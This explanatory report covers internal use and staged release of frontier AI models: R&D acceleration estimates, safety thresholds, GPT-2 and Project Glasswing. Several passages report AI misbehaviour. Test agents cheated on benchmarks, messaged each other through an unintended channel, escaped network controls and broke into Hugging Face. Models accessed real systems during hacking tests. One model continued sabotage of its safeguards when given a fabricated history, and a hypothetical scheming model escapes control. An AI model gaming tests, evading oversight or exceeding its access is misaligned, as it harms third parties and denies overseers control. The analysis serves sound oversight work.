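Anthropic's standard behavioural audit runs 2,300 simulated sessions on each model, which gives about a 0.2% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. An even chance would take about 693,000 sessions. Testers do better than this in practice because they deliberately create situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but they have to guess which situations those are. Ordinary use by a large staff provides both the number of sessions and the variety of situations.

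While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen the model take improper shortcuts to score well on tasks, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. Anthropic found out by using the model internally, which exposed the company to the risk. Based on what it learned, it urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse. Small-scale pilot use outside the company had produced no reports of serious incidents, so a cautious outside trial alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

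Whether a one-day check is enough depends on how much the company can undo afterwards. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its staff at once and restart an evaluation that the model stopped. But code the model has written for the training system and data it has produced for a successor stay in use until someone finds and checks them. A company could therefore start a new model on work that is easy to reverse and let it work on training other models only after weeks of monitoring.

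### How much internal use speeds up the next model

Internal use can also shorten the time available to decide about later models. If a model writes code faster and helps run more experiments, its successor is ready sooner, and that successor may speed up work on the one after it. Measures of this effect differ widely.

The largest figures measure output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, about what the figure implies for research produced an argument that faster coding alone could not explain the rise if engineers spend half their time coding and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. They could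 then only double their output, even if coding took no time at all, because the other work would fill the whole day. So either AI also speeds up the other work, or engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before. One commenter suspects the latter, and thinks that teams can now try more product ideas with little effort but find good ones about as often as they used to.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact share.

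METR instead looked at results, with a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

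The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

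According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But they are unlikely to explain all of METR's result, because its baseline period includes more than a year after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024.

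Readers cannot check the most important part of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Coverage also tends to omit the restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported without that qualification that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction matters because a model can improve quickly on problems with clear answers and more slowly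 on open-ended work.

### When Anthropic said it had crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

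In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but attributed the gain to causes other than AI-assisted research. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on this danger. METR thought the staff survey used to support that conclusion provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could take over all of the work.

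Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

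At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. If so, the public learned of it about 118 days late. The delay came partly from real uncertainty, since a speed-up of 1.97 can't be distinguished from one of 2 with data this noisy. But Anthropic had described that uncertainty more fully in private than in public.

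### What double speed does to decision time

If a company makes progress at *s* times its earlier speed and holds a model for *h* months, it makes as much progress during the hold as it used to make in *s* × *h* months. At double speed, a three-month hold covers what used to be six months of progress. To limit that to three months, the company would have to release the model within six weeks.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Old-pace progress during a three-month hold | Hold that covers three months of old-pace progress |
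|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 3.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 5.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 8.7 months | 1.0 month |

Faster research leaves less time to spare with the next model if people take as long as before to check and decide, though it does not by itself shorten a hold that has already begun. For example, if a developer needs 60 days of research to get from the first firm evidence of a dangerous skill to a model that staff use for real work, and a government needs 45 days to verify the evidence and act, the government has 15 days to spare. If research goes twice as fast, the 60 days become 30 and the government is 15 days late. AI can also speed up checking, as Opus 4.6 did when it read the training records of Mythos Preview,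 but it helps less with legal decisions or trials with human participants.

Stix and colleagues worked through a similar case in 2025. They took an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same result a year later. They then supposed that AI raised the yearly gain to nine times. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains multiply, it doubles the speed. A threefold gain would take half a year instead of a full year, since 9^½ = 3. This hypothetical speedup is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured test scores and not algorithmic efficiency.

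The speed may keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation assumes each gain in speed produces another, which a single estimate with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot establish. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

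### A model that shapes its successors

Faster research is more worrying because people can't be sure they can trust the models doing it. Stix and colleagues describe what might happen if a company unknowingly gave this work to a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In their example, a company tells a highly capable model to improve AI research, and the model does so well that it gets harder projects, more computing power and more autonomy. Ethics reviews, legal questions and staff disagreements then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, it makes more progress, which reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it protects its own position, and it can use its access to training and safety research to influence later models. By the time anyone notices, its copies may be working throughout the company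 and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

Anthropic assesses this danger by asking whether a model would try to cause such harm and whether it would succeed. It examines six routes to harm, including corrupting the training data of future models, planting weaknesses in code to help those models, and deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

The evidence on whether the model would try is mostly reassuring. Anthropic is fairly confident that the incidents with Mythos Preview were attempts to finish an assigned task by improper means, and it found no sign of a separate hidden goal. However, when researchers gave the model a fabricated history in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Its internal activity also often showed signs of concealment or rule-breaking that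 did not appear in its written reasoning.

The evidence on whether it would succeed is less comforting. The model already works on training other models, and it is better than its predecessor at hiding a side task. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

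Many of the conditions for the scenario are therefore present at one company, but there is no evidence of the central one, a model with a stable hidden aim. Waiting longer might not settle whether such a model exists. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle do nothing suspicious for many months to avoid getting caught, though it considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. With such a model, decision time might never begin, because nobody would learn what they needed to know.

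### Power that outsiders cannot see

In Stix and colleagues' other scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have sole use of a model far ahead of any other. They use it to gain economic or political power or, in the extreme case, to seize control of a government. The model does not have to misbehave for this to happen. Outsiders get no warning, because the model improves through better software rather than conspicuous new data centres.

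There is some evidence that progress can be hard to see from outside. METR found that computing power does not explain Anthropic's speed-up, which suggests that counting chips would have missed it. Public models also give an incomplete picture. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from them alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

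The secrecy is far from complete, however. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Anthropic has not released its Model 2, but it launched four other models within five months, which limits how far ahead of its customers it can get. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment published in May 2026. Outsiders can learn a good deal when a company lets them in, although the company can still keep much of the evidence from the public. None of the evidence here shows anyone using an internal model to seize power.

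How often outsiders get information also matters more as research speeds up. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. If research moved twice as fast, a regulator relying on the 90-day schedule could fall as far behind between reports as it previously would have in 180 days.

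## Can an unreleased model affect the outside world?

Yes. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The incidents with Mythos Preview earlier that year had mostly stayed within Anthropic's systems. A model can also affect the outside world without leaving its test environment if it finds something important. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

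### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. The break-in began with OpenAI's testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that would block such work for customers. It ran the models as agents in an environment without direct access to the internet.

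According to OpenAI's technical report, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched to the public that month, and a research model of similar size that only a few staff used. The research model was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and attributed only about 5% of the activity to Sol (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

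The agents were trying to cheat on a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not intended for communication between them, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they expected to find test solutions or clues to how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. The Decoder reports a forensic count of roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

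| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with new restrictions | 4 before |
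| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | 5 after |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its staff used their own AI tools to help detect and contain it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They could not tell which model was behind the attack, but co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote that its sophistication had made them suspect a frontier lab, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

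OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two as ones it had already replaced. Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in and four from Hugging Face's announcement.

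OpenAI's decision time was minus nine days if measured from the day it understood what had happened. Earlier warnings make it harder to say when OpenAI knew enough to act. Some staff had seen unauthorised internet use more than six weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. METR and Redwood have not independently confirmed OpenAI's account of its response. Their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, and their data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July.

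OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked down the weights. Two days later OpenAI ended all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July it shut down a checkpoint it had missed from the same family. Withdrawing a model that only a few employees used took nine days, longer than the few hours Anthropic needed to switch off Fable 5 for every customer. OpenAI also tightened its network controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and planned to monitor agents' reasoning more closely. Hugging Face could replace credentials and rebuild machines, but nobody could undo the copying of private data.

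The safeguards on released models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

### Three more cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents in which a model doing a hacking exercise had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed.

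| Model | Outside effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a company database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Suspected the truth, then decided it was still in a simulation |
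| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the last of these models was not intended for general release. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but three incidents under different conditions are too few to show a trend.

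The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them 85 to 114 days later. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's announcement, the intrusions might have stayed unknown for much longer.

"Escape" describes OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, although the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* grouped both cases as models escaping internal testing. OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left open by mistake. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation.

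### The weaknesses in cryptography

Switching the agents off would have ended the Hugging Face incident sooner. But switching off a model does not undo its discoveries, and by the summer of 2026 models had found weaknesses in cryptography.

On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them carried little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work. The internet was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test the candidates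 before everyone depended on them.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in the mathematics underlying cryptography already in use. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

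By then, the government had warned the public. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, urged immediately speeding up the switch to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

Outsiders cannot calculate how much time the government had because the companies withheld the dates of discovery. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks about the companies' progress had been going on since the summer. If so, officials knew of that progress at least ten weeks before the public warning, though they may not have known about the particular weaknesses.

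Nobody has reported an attack based on the findings, but they have already had effects, even though the methods stayed secret. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the December warning, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News.

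### Keeping a finding secret

A company can keep the weaknesses its model finds secret, but these weaknesses "have always existed", as Anthropic and OpenAI wrote. Another company, a foreign government or a mathematician working alone could find them without seeing the model. Secrecy therefore protects people only until someone else finds them, and everyone who depends on the affected methods has to replace those methods before then.

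Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The latest date for the two companies' own switch is the end of June 2027, 207 days after their announcement, and many other organisations will probably take longer. If a Chinese developer found the same weaknesses 90 days after the American companies, the switch would still be far from complete.

That comparison is rough, because a lag in general ability may not apply to code-breaking, and rivals would have to look in the right place. Knowing a weakness also doesn't mean being able to use it. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

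Even a careful announcement helps others somewhat, because they learn that there is something to find. The two companies did not disclose whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, the second company rediscovered them within months. If a weakness affects encryption, replacing the old methods cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, which may still be readable later.

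### The request for a pause

The NSA also tried to limit further discoveries. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to two anonymous sources in the Reuters story. One of them said Anthropic's research had been paused since October, and the sources said Google's pause began in November. VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

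The NSA was considering stricter rules, including requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work and letting the agency see significant findings first. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Sam Altman supported the government's authority on this and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

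*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a business interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

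Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of the sources. If China was 90 days behind in this work, those two months were about two-thirds of the American lead.

Theft is the best reason for a pause. An adversary who steals a finished attack doesn't have to spend time discovering it, so a company with poor security could hasten the attacks it wanted to prevent. A short pause to tighten security would reduce that danger, but a long one would leave defenders unaware of other weaknesses while researchers abroad kept looking for them. It also wouldn't fix the weaknesses the companies had already found, because the remedy for those was to replace the old methods.

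### Are these only testing accidents?

The newsletter The Peak objected that the Hugging Face break-in "wasn't entirely a bot gone rogue". OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told the models to pursue advanced attacks. On this view, a hacking test with faulty containment is a poor guide to how the models would behave once released to customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have evidence for this, but they also have an interest in believing it. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. When it later repeated such tests with the software and instructions used in its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They occurred in six runs, about one in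 every 23,500 it reviewed. OpenAI also had no release decision to make about the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for the public.

However, some of the behaviour appeared outside hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent that OpenAI had asked to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into an internal service because it could not open the files it needed. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, partly because training had rewarded it when it worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new problems that existing tests had missed. The company paused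 access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

The incident also showed that models could carry out a long attack on a real company's defences. This ability matters for release even if the behaviour was unusual, because anyone who obtained such a model without its safeguards could direct it to do the same. Developers use results about hacking ability to decide on access. OpenAI said in September that Astra's strongest hacking abilities would initially go only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

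The objection does not apply to the cryptographic findings, which came from researchers testing what the models could do before release, as critics of short testing periods want. The results were consequential because the tests worked. No containment failed, and no model attacked anyone.

The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a released model will behave with customers, but good evidence that a check applied only at release comes too late to prevent some effects. Waiting longer before release does not solve this, because developers spend part of that time running models with their safeguards off. Someone has to decide whether the test itself is safe to start. Anthropic has similarly written that its test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

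## What has staged release achieved?

Staged release has given some large software makers time to fix flaws and AI developers time to build safeguards. There is much less evidence that it has prevented attacks. In Project Glasswing, the best-documented trial so far, Anthropic used a restricted model to look for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, and about one in eight had a fix.

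### What each stage is for

Developers give several reasons for widening access in steps, and each one implies a different test of success.

| Purpose of a stage | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give defenders time | They fix serious flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers have equal ability | The flaws are still open when access widens |
| Reveal misuse while it is small | Misuse turns up in the first group and changes the next stage | Misuse appears only after general release |
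| Build safeguards | General release comes with new protection that holds | Users soon get around it |

If nobody misuses a model, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or there was little danger to begin with.

The value of a head start depends on more than its length. Suppose defenders get a model *H* days before attackers have anything as good. They close a flaw in time only if

finding + checking + repair + installation < *H*

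with each step counted in days. A better model mainly shortens the first step. If the other steps already take longer than *H*, faster discovery makes the list of known flaws longer without closing any more of them in time.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was trained on about 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model and published only the smallest. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

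OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish. It was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment.

| Date in 2019 | Size published | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 0 |
| May | 355 million | About 80 |
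| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could not withdraw a release or see what people did with the copies they downloaded. It therefore monitored misuse largely by watching online forums where people with a record of spreading disinformation might discuss the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people there had discussed misuse, mostly soon after the February announcement, but found no sign that anyone had carried it out. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

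During the staged release of GPT-2, outside researchers studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two weakened the case for holding the largest version back. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but considered that too low to rely on the detector alone.

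The schedule did not hold. On 22 August, two days after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's students from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They built it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Their copy performed similarly to the original, so the full-sized capability was effectively released on day 189, 75 days before OpenAI released its model.

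Others did wait. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the model, but he decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that two other research teams had adopted staged release. However, waiting was voluntary, and one group's release was enough to end the delay for everyone.

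Critics had objected from the first day. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, considered GPT-2 an ordinary advance and criticised the alarm around it in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). Hugh Zhang argued in an essay for the online magazine The Gradient that people had learned to doubt photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and that wide access to GPT-2 would teach them the same caution about text.

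The critics were probably right that OpenAI overstated the danger of GPT-2, since the feared flood of machine-written propaganda did not follow its full release. OpenAI's case for practising staged release on a model that might turn out to be harmless is harder to dismiss. The company learned how to work with outside testers, and that two determined students could release a comparable model before it had released its own in full.

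### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Cisco and Cloudflare, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally good model. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

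Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that after one month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

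Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals that make this part of the work easier to follow from outside. The model first flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. One of six security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. Anthropic skips the security firm for some reports, often because maintainers have asked for everything at once.

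The May totals below come from Anthropic's update and from the dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) quoted at the time. The November totals come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
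| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a fix doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled.

### Repair as the limit

The security company VulnCheck judges the record more harshly. Anthropic's public ledger has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The other entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings or flaws that Anthropic had yet to report.

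Of the 5,083 flaws in the ledger that had been reported to maintainers, 4% were marked as fixed. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and gets 0.6%. That makes the project look worse than it is, because Anthropic had reported only a fraction of the candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

The dashboard's higher figure of 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that VulnCheck had used the lower one. The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard total rose from 421, the figure in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, to 629,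 so repair was slow but had not stalled.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. When their number jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. He has better evidence for that concern in the 18 flaws on the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

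Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article came out on 11 November, but it has answered some of the criticism in its own publications. In May, it said the patch count was low partly because the project was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also conceded that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

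Anthropic and VulnCheck therefore agree on the main point, that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. People have to check the findings before they can repair anything, and this checking is a separate bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

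The service announced in that post, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers receive findings without waiting for the review. The reports come with proposed fixes, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), but maintainers are left to sort real flaws from false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 assessed in public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting a verdict. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws openly because it receives so many.

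Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of the "unpatched" flaws are false alarms and the true repair rate must be higher than 12%. Claude also overrated the severity of many real flaws. Where the ledger had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Repair is much faster where a company owns the code and pays people to fix it. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla's 271 fixes are further evidence of this. The same head start therefore helps organisations with their own security staff much more than it helps volunteers.

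The time available was also short by the industry's standards. The public launch of Fable 5 on 9 June came 63 days after the partners got Mythos Preview, so a maintainer who received a report on the first day still had 27 of the customary 90 days left. By 22 May, 45 days in, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Many users also take a long time to install a patch after its release.

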